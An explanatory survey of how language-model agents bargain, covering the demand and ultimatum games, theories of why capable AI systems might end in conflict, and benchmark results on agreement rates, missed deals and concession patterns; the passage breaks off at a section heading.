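# Stubbornness, deadlock and fairness norms in negotiations between language-model agents

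## Bargaining, incompatible demands and language-model agents

In bargaining, two or more parties try to agree on how to divide something. Each would rather have a deal than none, but they prefer different deals. Examples include haggling over a used car, wage talks, lawsuit settlements and border negotiations. Since 2023, researchers have studied bargaining between language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two models haggle over a price, divide a sum of money or respond to a threat, and the researchers record whether they reach a deal and on what terms. Researchers are interested partly because procurement and online marketplaces depend on bargaining. Some also worry about conflict, because if AI systems come to negotiate for companies or governments, a habit of holding out could do far more harm than losing a sale.

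### How a language model becomes a negotiator

A language model on its own only continues text. To make it negotiate, experimenters give it a role, a goal and a protocol, so that its messages count as moves. For example, they might tell one copy of the model that it is selling a bicycle and needs at least 60, and another that it is the buyer and can pay up to 80. Neither sees the other's limit. A program passes messages between them, adding each one to a transcript that both read before their next turn, until they strike a deal, one leaves or the turns run out.

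*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up of this type. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer answers, and the two alternate for at most ten rounds. On each turn the model writes some reasoning that the other side never sees, then issues up to three structured commands. It can make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past market prices, wait, or quit. The set-up uses commands because free text is hard to score. For example, "I might manage 70" could be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. The program records a deal only when one side formally accepts a price that the other has formally offered.

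An agent's payoff is a number that the experimenters compute afterwards, not money, and the agent's goal is written in its instructions. Bergemann and colleagues also gave their agents negotiating advice (open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, leave when leaving is right) and required them to calculate their own payoff before acting. Their results therefore describe a model together with that advice, and the same model with a simpler prompt might bargain differently.

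Other experimenters change the protocol. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the model faces a simulated counterpart with a hidden price limit, a hidden degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Offers may only move towards the other side, so an agent can repeat a demand but cannot harden it. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), both agents submit a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint, so a bid of 72 and an ask of 66 give a price of 69. Otherwise they try again, and if the last round ends without a trade, both get zero.

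Self-play is negotiation between two copies of one model, and cross-play is negotiation between two different models. Bergemann and colleagues ran both, with five models from 2025 each playing buyer and seller against every model, including itself. This made 25 pairings, five of them self-play. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 items, for 15,000 negotiations in all. Self-play shows what happens when both agents have the same habits, such as refusing to move first, while cross-play shows how those habits fare against other models. In either case the outcome depends on both agents, so a failed negotiation does not by itself show which one was stubborn.

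### Available deals and the kinds of no-deal

The seller's 60 and the buyer's 80 are their reservation values, the worst price each would accept. If they fail to agree, each gets the disagreement outcome, which here is zero. At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 80 − *p*. Any price between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than no deal, and their gains always add up to 20. At 65 the seller gains 5 and the buyer 15, while at 70 each gains 10.

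*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) defines a two-party bargaining problem in general terms as a set *F* of possible agreements, each written as a pair of payoffs, and a disagreement point *d* = (*d*₁, *d*₂). The parties bargain over which point in *F* to choose, and there are several competing norms of fairness for choosing it.

Reservation values often come from outside the talks. *PieArena* (2026) defines a party's walk-away payoff as the best it could get from any outside option. If a neighbour has made a firm offer of 66 for the bicycle, the seller's reservation value rises from 60 to 66, and a price of 63 is no longer available. *PieArena* also excludes agreements that are only as good as walking away, since a party may then prefer to save itself the trouble. Without the neighbour's offer, a price of exactly 60 would therefore not count as an available deal, though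 Bergemann and colleagues would include it.

If the seller will accept no less than 60 and the buyer can pay no more than 50, no price suits both sides. At 55, for example, each would lose 5. The right result is for them to part without a deal, which is called a correct no-deal. If the buyer could have paid 80 and the talks still failed, the result is an avoidable no-deal. A deadlock occurs when the agents reach the turn limit with neither an agreement nor an explicit exit, and it can be either correct or avoidable, depending on the price limits.

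| How the talks end | Seller needs 60, buyer can pay 80 | Seller needs 60, buyer can pay 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | At 65, both gain | At 55, both lose |
| One side quits | Avoidable no-deal | Correct no-deal |
| Turn limit reached | Avoidable no-deal, by deadlock | Correct no-deal, by deadlock |

The agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, combines cases where an acceptable deal was available with cases where none was. Of the 600 items in the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, 400 had an available deal and 200 did not. Two agents that made no mistakes would agree on exactly those 400, a rate of 67%. But a pair that agreed on 300 of the 400 and on 100 of the other 200 would also score 67%, despite missing 100 available deals and making 100 that at least one side should have refused. Bergemann and colleagues therefore report the two groups separately.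 Where no deal was available, their agents seldom broke their limits. Buyers paid too much in at most 0.4% of negotiations, and sellers accepted too little in between 0% (OpenAI's o3) and 2.3% (OpenAI's GPT-4.1). The compulsory payoff check may have helped. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, by contrast, the buyer's limit always exceeds the seller's, so every failure to agree is avoidable.

### The demand game and the ultimatum game

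Two much simpler games leave out the back-and-forth. The first, the Nash demand game, goes back to the mathematician John Nash. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) proposed building a theory of bargaining either by listing the properties that a reasonable settlement should have or by modeling the negotiation itself as a game in which each player chooses separately. The demand game takes the second approach. Two players each name a share of a fixed total, say 100, without knowing what the other will name. If the two demands fit within the total, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

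Demands of 50 and 40 are compatible, and the remaining 10 goes to nobody. Demands of 60 and 60 are incompatible because they total 120, so both players get zero, although dozens of splits would have left each of them with something. The rules do little to help players avoid incompatible demands. Every pair of demands that totals exactly 100, such as 50 and 50, 60 and 40, or 90 and 10, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own demand. Even 100 and 100 is an equilibrium, since a player whose opponent demands everything gets nothing whatever it asks for. The players have to settle on the same equilibrium when each prefers a different one, a difficulty that also arises in smaller games such as Chicken and Battle of the Sexes.

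In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a way to divide a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* applies the same structure to a territorial dispute, in which one actor makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide the territory and war follows if the other refuses.

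Players fail to reach a deal for different reasons in the two games. In the demand game, a player who means to be reasonable can still cause a loss by guessing the other player's demand wrong. In an ultimatum game, the responder sees the offer before deciding, so turning down 20 out of 100 means choosing zero over 20. In money terms, that no-deal is always avoidable. Whether the rejection is a mistake depends on whether the responder cares about anything besides money, such as a norm under which 20 is too little.

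### Why capable agents can still end in conflict

The theory of conflict gives reasons to doubt that all such failures come from poor reasoning and will fade as models improve. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why artificial general intelligences (AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better) would ever fight when some settlement would leave all of them better off. Clifton builds on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 work on why rational states go to war. The main causes Clifton lists are private information, inability to commit to a settlement, and miscoordination, of which incompatible commitments are the central example.

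In the bicycle sale, private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose the seller has one last offer to make and believes there is a 70% chance that the buyer can pay 80 and a 30% chance that the buyer's limit is 65. Asking 64 brings a sure gain of 4. Asking 79 brings a gain of 19 with probability 0.7, or 13.3 on average, so the seller asks 79. Three times in ten, it loses a buyer who would have paid 62, even though its reasoning was sound. The buyer with the limit of 65 would like to reveal it, but a buyer who could pay 80 would claim the same limit, so the seller has little reason to believe the claim without proof. As Clifton notes, private information leads to conflict only where agents cannot disclose it or have reason not to.

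Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. It shows that when both sides' limits are private, no trading scheme can secure every worthwhile trade while also giving both sides reason to be truthful, leaving neither worse off for taking part and needing no outside subsidy. A missed deal is therefore "avoidable" only for someone who knows both limits. Even two excellent negotiators would miss some deals if each knew only its own limit, so a handful of failures is weak evidence of stubbornness.

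The second cause is the inability to commit to a settlement. In one of Clifton's examples, country A expects country B to become much stronger. Both might prefer a peace in which B promises not to exploit its future strength, but if nothing can make B keep the promise, A may do better to attack now. In another, two countries contest an indivisible holy site. A lottery would be less destructive than a war, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result. This cause is mostly absent from the price tests, because an accepted offer is final and the buyer cannot take the bicycle without paying.

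Incompatible commitments are harder to prevent by design. A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices, and it helps the player who makes it if the other side learns of it in time and gives way. In the demand game, each player might believe that the other will demand 40 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.3. Demanding 40 then guarantees 40, while demanding 60 yields 42 on average (0.7 × 60), so each player expects to do slightly better by demanding 60. Both therefore demand 60 and get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda describes an AI version in which two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because verification takes time, each finds out about the other's commitment only after making its own.

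Clifton argues that better technology could ease the first two causes. AI systems might let a counterpart inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor bound to a treaty. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, extends earlier work on mutually transparent computer programs to cases with private information. None of this removes the third cause, since agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to, and more agents may make commitments if those commitments are easier to believe. Conditional commitments could help, such as an agreement to open a second round of bargaining if the first demands are incompatible.

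An agent may also not mind the conflict. Clifton mentions spite, where harm to the other side counts as a gain, and unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish indefinitely than accept a settlement other than its favourite. Clifton thinks the pure forms are unlikely. Milder versions still shrink the range of deals that an agent prefers to conflict, which makes the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

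### DiGiovanni's model of bargaining with commitments

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) centres on commitments. Two agents, Alice and Bob, contest a resource. Before a time *T*, each can commit to a way of bargaining, learn or decline to learn what the other has committed to, or prepare by thinking and building new abilities. *T* is the moment when each knows which full bargaining procedure the other has committed to. The procedures then run, and each agent reports its demands and what it will do if they clash. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If they are incompatible, as when Alice has locked in 50% and Bob 70%, each takes its outside option, which might mean leaving the resource alone or starting a fight.

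The procedures can be conditional. For example, Alice might commit to demanding everything if she can prove that Bob's procedure would give in, and to accepting no less than half otherwise. Waiting to see Bob's commitment first does not necessarily help her. Bob gains from a high demand only if he expects it to influence her, so Alice may avoid learning of his commitment until she can make the one she wants. Bob can do the same, in which case each commits without knowing what the other has done. DiGiovanni therefore does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, and defends that choice in a follow-up, *Taboo "equilibrium"*. The model also allows for ways to limit the damage from a clash, such as surrogate goals, which aim to redirect threats toward something harmless.

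DiGiovanni lists the model's considerable simplifications. Every commitment is fully credible, there is no private information, only two agents interact at a time, and the model omits the choices of the AIs' developers. DiGiovanni expects that relaxing the first two assumptions would make little difference to which remedies look most promising, but those assumptions matter more when interpreting experiments. In the bicycle sale, each side's limit is secret, and an agent that announces "60 is my final offer" can go to 55 on its next turn. The price tests and the model thus start from nearly opposite assumptions, so an agent that misses a deal in a price test may be responding to uncertainty that the model leaves out.

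## How often agents fail to reach a deal that was available

Even careful negotiators will miss a few deals when each side's limits are private, but measured failure rates range from about 1% to nearly 100%. Improvements in models since the first experiments probably explain part of that range, though some of the worst results come from August 2026. The failure rate also depends heavily on how many acceptable deals exist, who the other negotiator is, and what the experimenters count as an agreement.

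### Two parties with private payoff tables

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), pairs of agents negotiated one or two issues in a given setting, such as a landlord and a tenant discussing a lease. Each agent had a private payoff table listing the possible terms on each issue and what each was worth to it. On every turn, an agent wrote a private note, including the offers it would accept, and then a public message. Talks ended when both agents used a set phrase to signal agreement, or after ten rounds. Both got zero unless they settled every issue.

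The agents could not walk out, so every failure was a deadlock. They could have avoided each one by agreeing to a split near the middle of the tables, which would have given both sides more than the nothing they got without a deal.

Two agents could both use the agreement phrase while their notes recorded different terms. Davidson and colleagues therefore counted a "soft" agreement when the notes matched, and a "hard" agreement when the notes matched and both agents had used the phrase.

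| Model | Soft agreement, self-play | Hard agreement, self-play | Soft agreement, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 61% | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 46% | 40% | 48% |
| Command (Cohere) | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 28% | 19% | 42% |
| chat-bison (Google) | 19% | 10% | 43% |

Claude 2 ranks first by the soft measure and GPT-3.5 by the hard one. In more than half of Claude 2's soft agreements, the two agents reached matching terms but did not both say so, so they had not concluded a deal. Meta's Llama 2 models are missing from the table because they failed the qualifying test of reaching one agreement in ten attempts on a single issue.

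GPT-4 was the most capable model in the group and kept almost perfectly to the required format and length. Yet when negotiating against itself, it reached agreement in only 28% of talks, which lasted an average of 9.6 out of a possible ten rounds. Its soft agreement rate was 75% in games with one contested issue, where each side's gain is the other's loss. With two contested issues, the rate was 35% when both sides had the same priorities and 5% when their priorities differed.

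That 5% figure is odd, because different priorities ought to make a deal more valuable. If two people share a pizza and one is very hungry while the other mainly wants a thick crust, the hungry one can take more slices and let the other choose the crust, and both do better than by compromising equally on both. The GPT-4 agents had more to gain from a deal, yet they almost never made one. The sample was small, though, because GPT-4 played just over 15 runs per game on average to limit costs, and the standard error on the 5% was 5 percentage points.

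Davidson and colleagues also included issues on which both sides wanted the same thing, such as plenty of cheese. GPT-4 reached agreement in 58% of these talks and averaged 0.99 of the maximum payoff when it did. Claude 2 reached agreement in 75% but averaged 0.61 in those deals. With failures counted as zero, GPT-4 still earned more than Claude 2, 0.57 compared with 0.46. GPT-4's 42% failure rate is hard to attribute to stubbornness, because neither side could gain at the other's expense by holding out.

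GPT-4's overall rate rose from 28% in self-play to 42% in cross-play. Davidson and colleagues read the general rise in cross-play as promising evidence that strong models could teach weaker ones, but GPT-4's results by game give reason for caution. Its rate rose only in the games with two issues. It fell from 75% to 59% on a single contested issue and from 58% to 50% on a single shared-interest issue. The plain average of its six self-play rates is already 42%, so the overall figure of 28% must give more weight to the harder games, and some of the apparent gain may come from that weighting. A model's cross-play rate also depends partly on its partners. Google's chat-bison went from 19% to 43%, perhaps only because it was no longer negotiating with itself.

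### Six parties and a voting rule

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a role-play exercise used to teach negotiation. Six parties discuss a project such as an airport. One proposes and manages it, another funds it and has a veto, and the rest include groups that would benefit, groups that oppose it and environmentalists who want limits on it. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible packages. Each party has secret scores for the options, which add up to at most 100 for a package, and a minimum total it will accept.

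A package passes if it meets the thresholds of at least five of the six parties, and those five must include the proposer and the funder. In the standard game, 55 of the 720 packages pass, so a package picked at random would pass about 8% of the time. The proposer opens with its ideal package. The agents then take 24 turns in shuffled order, four each, and see only the last six messages. Finally, the proposer submits one package.

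A program decides whether that package passes by comparing it with the secret thresholds, without a vote. A party that had objected to the package throughout would still count as a supporter if it cleared that party's threshold. If the package fails, each party normally receives its threshold as its payoff. A party with a threshold of 50 that turns down a package worth 55 therefore loses only 5 points, whereas in Davidson and colleagues' games, an agent got nothing if the negotiation failed.

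Abdelnabi and colleagues instructed all six agents to compromise and ran each experiment 20 times, with copies of one model in every role.

| Model | Final package passed | Proposer suggested a passing package at some point | Agents' proposals below their own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76% | 95% | 11% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 95% | 11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 100% | 4% |
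| Llama 2 13B | 57% | 82% | 16% |
| Gemini Pro | 45% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 33% | 19% |

The second column of results is higher than the first for every model. With Llama 3 70B, the proposer suggested a workable package in every game but ended on an unworkable one in 40% of them. The protocol contributed to this by giving agents no way to lock in a package before the end. GPT-3.5 agents made a more basic mistake, as nearly a fifth of the packages they proposed fell below the proposing agent's own minimum. This is an arithmetic error and not evidence about willingness to compromise.

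Abdelnabi and colleagues made the game harder by changing the thresholds so that fewer packages passed. GPT-4 succeeded in 65% of games when 30 packages passed and in 30% when 17 did. Even in the hardest version, its proposer put forward a passing package at some point in 70% of games. Success also varied between games with the same number of passing packages. In three new games with 57 each, GPT-4 succeeded 65%, 70% and 86% of the time. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the two harder games were more competitive because nearly every party cared about nearly every issue.

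The instructions mattered even more than the thresholds. GPT-4's 81% came from the best of six prompt structures. Another version also told each agent to calculate its score for each earlier proposal and list three candidate packages before speaking. With this prompt, the same model in the same game succeeded only 15% of the time, missing an available deal in 85% of runs instead of 19%. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, GPT-4 agents that listed candidates tended to choose packages that scored well for themselves. With only 20 runs, a rate near 81% has a standard error of about 9 points, and picking the best of six versions slightly inflates the result, but neither comes close to explaining the 66-point gap.

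One weak participant could also lower the success rate for all six. When GPT-3.5 played the proposer and GPT-4 played everyone else, the success rate dropped from 81% to 50%. It also fell when one agent was instructed to be greedy or to sabotage the talks.

In the 2024 NeurIPS version of their paper, Abdelnabi and colleagues added a seven-party game with 2,880 possible packages and compared the models with random and rule-based players. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did significantly better than those baselines, while the smaller models mostly failed. GPT-3.5 without structured reasoning steps succeeded in none of its games, which is worse than choosing a package at random.

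### Near-universal agreement in 2026

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports very different results. A seller who makes a product for 30 a unit negotiates with a buyer who resells it for 60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). They alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and if they never agree, both get zero. Because there is a margin of 30 on every unit sold, a contract that benefits both sides always exists.

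Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the 2,160 self-play negotiations in the main block and failed in 24. The three flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) had no failures. The baseline tier, made up of older models, reached a deal in 96.8% of its negotiations.

The benchmark for these results is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other, and updates those beliefs as offers come in. When the buyer moves first, ideal players settle in the first round, because high-demand and low-demand buyers make different offers and the seller can tell them apart. When the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Ideal players therefore take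 1.25 rounds on average, compared with 2.98 for the models.

Whether that delay counts as a failure depends on how quickly a deal loses value. In the main experiments, each agent's prompt gave a discount factor δ, and a payoff reached in round *t* was worth δ^(*t* − 1) of its face value. A deal in round three keeps 81% of its value at δ = 0.9 and 16% at δ = 0.4. The models captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit before discounting and 66.2% after it, compared with 96.4% after discounting for the equilibrium. The flagship models were the slowest, at 3.25 rounds. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test, since a round of messages between two models takes seconds and may cost a real company almost nothing. That seems right, so the undiscounted figure is the better guide to how much value the agents lost by failing to agree.

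The high agreement rate includes some bad contracts. Both agents had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose them money, but baseline models accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations, even though a profitable one was available each time. Counting only contracts in which neither side loses money lowers the baseline tier's agreement rate from 96.8% to roughly 78%. The share of loss-making contracts was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagship models.

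Models that almost always reached a deal settled on very different terms. In self-play, the buyer took an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

TERMS-Bench, the price test with a simulated counterpart, shows the same combination of near-total agreement and unequal results. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each. A deal was available in 1,200 of these, and the two price limits did not overlap in the other 600. Ending without a deal was worth zero to both sides. When a deal was available, 12 of the 13 models reached one in 95.1% to 99.9% of negotiations (the paper's text puts the lower end at 93.4%). GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, reached one in 52.2%.

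Zhang and colleagues then measured how much of the available gain each agent secured for itself. If the seller needs 60 and the buyer can pay 80, a seller who gets 74 has captured 14 of the 20, or 0.7. An agent's average, counting failures as zero, is its agreement rate multiplied by its average share when it does agree:

| Agent | Agreed when a deal was available | Share of the gain when it agreed | Overall share |
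|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Script conceding 30% per offer | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Script conceding 1% per offer | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |

GLM-5.1 missed about one available deal in twenty, more than any other recent model, but still had the second-best overall result. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro missed about one in a thousand and finished near the bottom. An agent that never misses a deal may be conceding too much, and risking a few failures can be in the agent's own interest. The seller in the bicycle example takes the same kind of risk by asking 79, knowing that three buyers in ten will refuse.

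The two scripts at the bottom of the table concede a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their own price limit with each offer. The script that concedes 30% reaches agreement as often as the best language model. The one that concedes 1% hardly moves, yet it reaches a deal in 92.2% of cases, largely because the simulated counterpart tends to keep moving towards its own limit. Two of these 1% scripts negotiating with each other would make very little progress towards a deal. A high agreement rate on this test therefore depends partly on the counterpart and does not rule out that an agent is stubborn.

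Zhang and colleagues also counted agreements in the 600 negotiations that should have ended without one. Twelve models made none, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one (0.17%). The counterpart never goes past its limit, so Qwen3.6-Plus must have gone past its own.

All 13 models captured less of the available gain when the counterpart's messages gave useful hints about its attitude than when the messages gave little away, even though the extra information should have helped. The largest loss was 0.063 of the available gain, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly language led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain worse.

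### Counting missed deals when some talks should fail

In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, Lee (2026) mainly studied whether agents from different organisations can save money by agreeing to write to each other in a shorter notation. To test this, Lee built a negotiation over a software purchase with five issues: seats, price, contract length, support level and start date. A program checks all 1,440 possible packages against both sides' limits, so Lee knew before each dialogue whether an acceptable package existed. Lee varied the limits to create some cases with many acceptable packages, some with few and some with none.

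Lee sorted the endings into four classes. An ending is correct if the agents agree on an acceptable package, or declare an impasse when there is none. It is a search failure if an acceptable package exists but the agents declare an impasse or run out of turns. The other two classes are errors: agreeing when no package was acceptable to both, and agreeing on the wrong package when an acceptable one existed. Lee also counted talks that ran out of turns when no package was acceptable as search failures, although they are correct no-deals by the definitions used so far.

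In the baseline condition, where the agents wrote ordinary English, 241 of the 360 dialogues across three pairs of models had an acceptable package. Of those 241, 102 (42%) ended in a declared impasse. The true failure rate was higher, because the 102 do not include dialogues that hit the turn limit. Lee also reports that 80 of the 360 dialogues ended correctly and three ended with agreement on a wrong package. Even if all 83 were agreements in dialogues where a deal was available, the agents failed to reach a deal in at least 158 of the 241 (66%).

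The main pair, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did far worse, reaching one agreement in 118 dialogues even though 77 had an acceptable package. The pair declared an impasse in 39 of those 77 dialogues (51%) and in 26 of the 41 with no acceptable package (63%). Its declarations of impasse were therefore very weak evidence that no deal was possible.

In another condition, the agents first had to agree on a shorthand and then use it to negotiate. The main pair agreed on a shorthand in 121 of 135 dialogues, but on the purchase in only nine. Its rate of declaring an impasse when a deal was available rose to 78%. Across all three pairs, the rise was smaller, from 42% to 50%.

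These models are small and cheap, and Lee switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so a company would not choose them for important negotiations. Every message to an agent ended with the number of turns left and a reminder of the commands for accepting a deal and for declaring an impasse. Reminding the agents each turn that they could give up may well have made them more likely to do so, but Lee did not test them without the reminder.

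### Why these rates do not fit on one scale

These studies measured different things, so comparing their results by year does not show that failure has nearly disappeared except among small models.

| Study | Was a deal always available? | Payoff without a deal | What counted as agreement | Who was on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Yes | Zero | Matching private notes, with or without a set phrase | A copy or another model |
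| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Yes, but few of the 720 packages passed | Usually the party's own threshold | The final package cleared enough secret thresholds | Five other agents, usually copies |
| Liang and Xu | Yes | Zero | A formal acceptance | A copy, in the main block |
| Zhang and colleagues | In two-thirds of cases | Zero | A formal acceptance | A simulated counterpart |
| Lee | In about two-thirds of cases | Not reported | Acceptance by both sides | Another small model or a copy |

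Several models took part in more than one of these studies, and the rates for three of them differed widely from one study to another. GPT-4, for example, agreed with itself in 28% of Davidson and colleagues' two-party talks but succeeded in 81% of the six-party games, even though one would expect those to be harder.

GPT-4o-mini reached 52% of the available deals in TERMS-Bench. In the supply-chain study, each model played 240 self-play negotiations and all nine models together failed to agree 24 times, so GPT-4o-mini must have reached a deal in at least 90% of its negotiations.

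The gap is even wider for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liang and Xu report that it captured 98.7% of the possible profit when negotiating with itself. A failed negotiation counts as zero profit, so it must have reached a deal at least that often. In Lee's test, it was paired with GPT-5.4 nano, had its reasoning switched off, and made one deal in 118 dialogues.

Part of the explanation is that some deals are easier to find than others. If a buyer and a seller haggling over a single price both keep conceding, they will almost certainly reach a price acceptable to both. With five issues, two agents can keep conceding on points the other side doesn't care about and never reach a package that works for both.

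How hard an agent should bargain also depends on what it gets if the talks fail. Suppose an agent can accept 50 out of 100 or hold out for 60. If it gets nothing without a deal, holding out is worthwhile only when the chance of getting 60 is above 83%. In the six-party game, a party with a threshold of 50 still gets 50 if the talks fail. If a package worth 55 is on the table, holding out for 60 is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 50%. An agent that bargained equally well in both games would therefore risk failure more often in the second. The instructions favour the opposite result, since Abdelnabi and colleagues told their agents to compromise, while Davidson and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own payoff.

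Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, because every model faced the same cases under the same rules. They suggest that newer models are better at simple price negotiations. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the available deals, while no newer model missed more than about 7%. In the supply-chain study, 23 of the 24 failures came from the oldest tier of models. Neither study covered negotiations over several issues at once with limits that made most packages unacceptable. Agents failed most often under those conditions, both in 2023 and in Lee's dialogues of August 2026. Current flagship models have not been tested in such games with reasoning switched on, so their failure rate there is unknown.

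## Why negotiations between agents stall

An agreement rate shows how often talks fail, but not why. An agent might barely change its offers, keep talking long after it should have left, or lose track of the other side's concessions. Two agents can also agree on a division and then each claim something other than their agreed share. Researchers have studied these causes mostly in separate experiments, and their measures of "rigidity" and "deadlock" do not always match the ordinary meanings of those words.

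### Offers that barely move

A negotiator can hold firm by never changing its offer, by conceding in tiny steps, or by refusing to concede for most of the talks and then conceding quickly. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes such patterns by fitting a curve to each side's offers in a negotiation over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay up to $235,000, so a deal was always possible.

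The curve is *y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*), where *x* is the turn number and *y* is the offer. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 and is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The parameter *d* is the price at the centre of the curve, and *b* is half the distance between its two flat ends. The size of *a* sets how quickly the offers move, and its sign sets their direction. The parameter *c* shifts the curve in time, so the offers move fastest at turn *c*/*a*. Older models made the concession a power of the elapsed time, which gives a curve that can speed up or slow down but cannot start flat, move quickly and then go flat again.

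Suppose a seller's five offers, in thousands of dollars, are 237.8, 236.6, 232.0, 227.4 and 226.2. The curve with *a* = −1, *b* = 6, *c* = −3 and *d* = 232 passes through all five. The seller lowers the price by 1.2 on the first step, 4.6 on each of the next two, and 1.2 on the last. A steadier seller with the same first and last offers might offer 237.8, 235.3, 232.0, 228.7 and 226.2, which fits *a* = −0.4 and *b* = 8.7.

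Shah and colleagues derive two measures from the curve. One is burstiness, the peak speed of concession, which they calculate as τ = |*a*| × *b* after rescaling both parameters to run from 0 to 1 across all the fitted negotiations. Before rescaling, the first seller's peak speed is $6,000 a turn and the second's is about $3,500. If |*a*| ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 across the set and *b* from 1 to 11, the first seller would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second about 0.10. The same offers would get different scores in a different set of negotiations, so burstiness values from two studies are not comparable.

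The Concession-Rigidity Index is CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of rounds and 1.32/|*a*| is the length, in turns, of the steep middle stretch of the curve. (The 1.32 is correct if the stretch ends at the points where the slope changes fastest. The condition that Shah and colleagues state for the ends would give 1.76.) The first seller's index is 1 − 1.32/5 = 0.74, and the second's is 1 − 1.32/(0.4 × 5) = 0.34.

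Both sellers gave up the same $11,600, so a high index means the concessions came in a short burst, not that they were small. The index also doesn't work for the most stubborn agents. A seller who repeats 240 five times has *b* = 0, so any value of *a* fits equally well and the index is undefined. A seller who lowers the price by $100 every turn traces almost a straight line and scores near zero, as does one who lowers it by $3,000.

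Shah and colleagues compared human negotiations from an earlier experiment on the same house with 100 self-play negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models:

| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's index | Seller's index | Buyer's burstiness | Seller's burstiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
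| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.008 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

By this index, people were more rigid than every model when buying, and than every model except GPT-4o-mini when selling. People tended to hold a position and then move quickly, while models acting as buyers moved more gradually. The pattern was similar when the two sides exchanged only numbers.

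The models were inflexible in another way, because their prices hardly responded to how strong each side's position was. Shah and colleagues wrote six scenarios that changed the parties' alternatives and time pressure. In one, a recession had left the seller desperate to get rid of the house. In another, the buyer had several similar houses to choose from and was in no hurry. When the prompt also described the house and recent local sales, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano at $235,000 in five of them. (These counts come from the paper's table of prices. Its text gives lower ones.)

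The prompts probably explain some of this. In these scenarios the buyer's instructions gave $225,000 as its target price, which was also the seller's minimum. A buyer that kept offering $225,000 was therefore following its instructions, and could match the seller's minimum without working out what it was. Shah and colleagues do not report how many negotiations failed, so their results do not show whether inflexible offers led to deadlock.

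### Agents that do not leave

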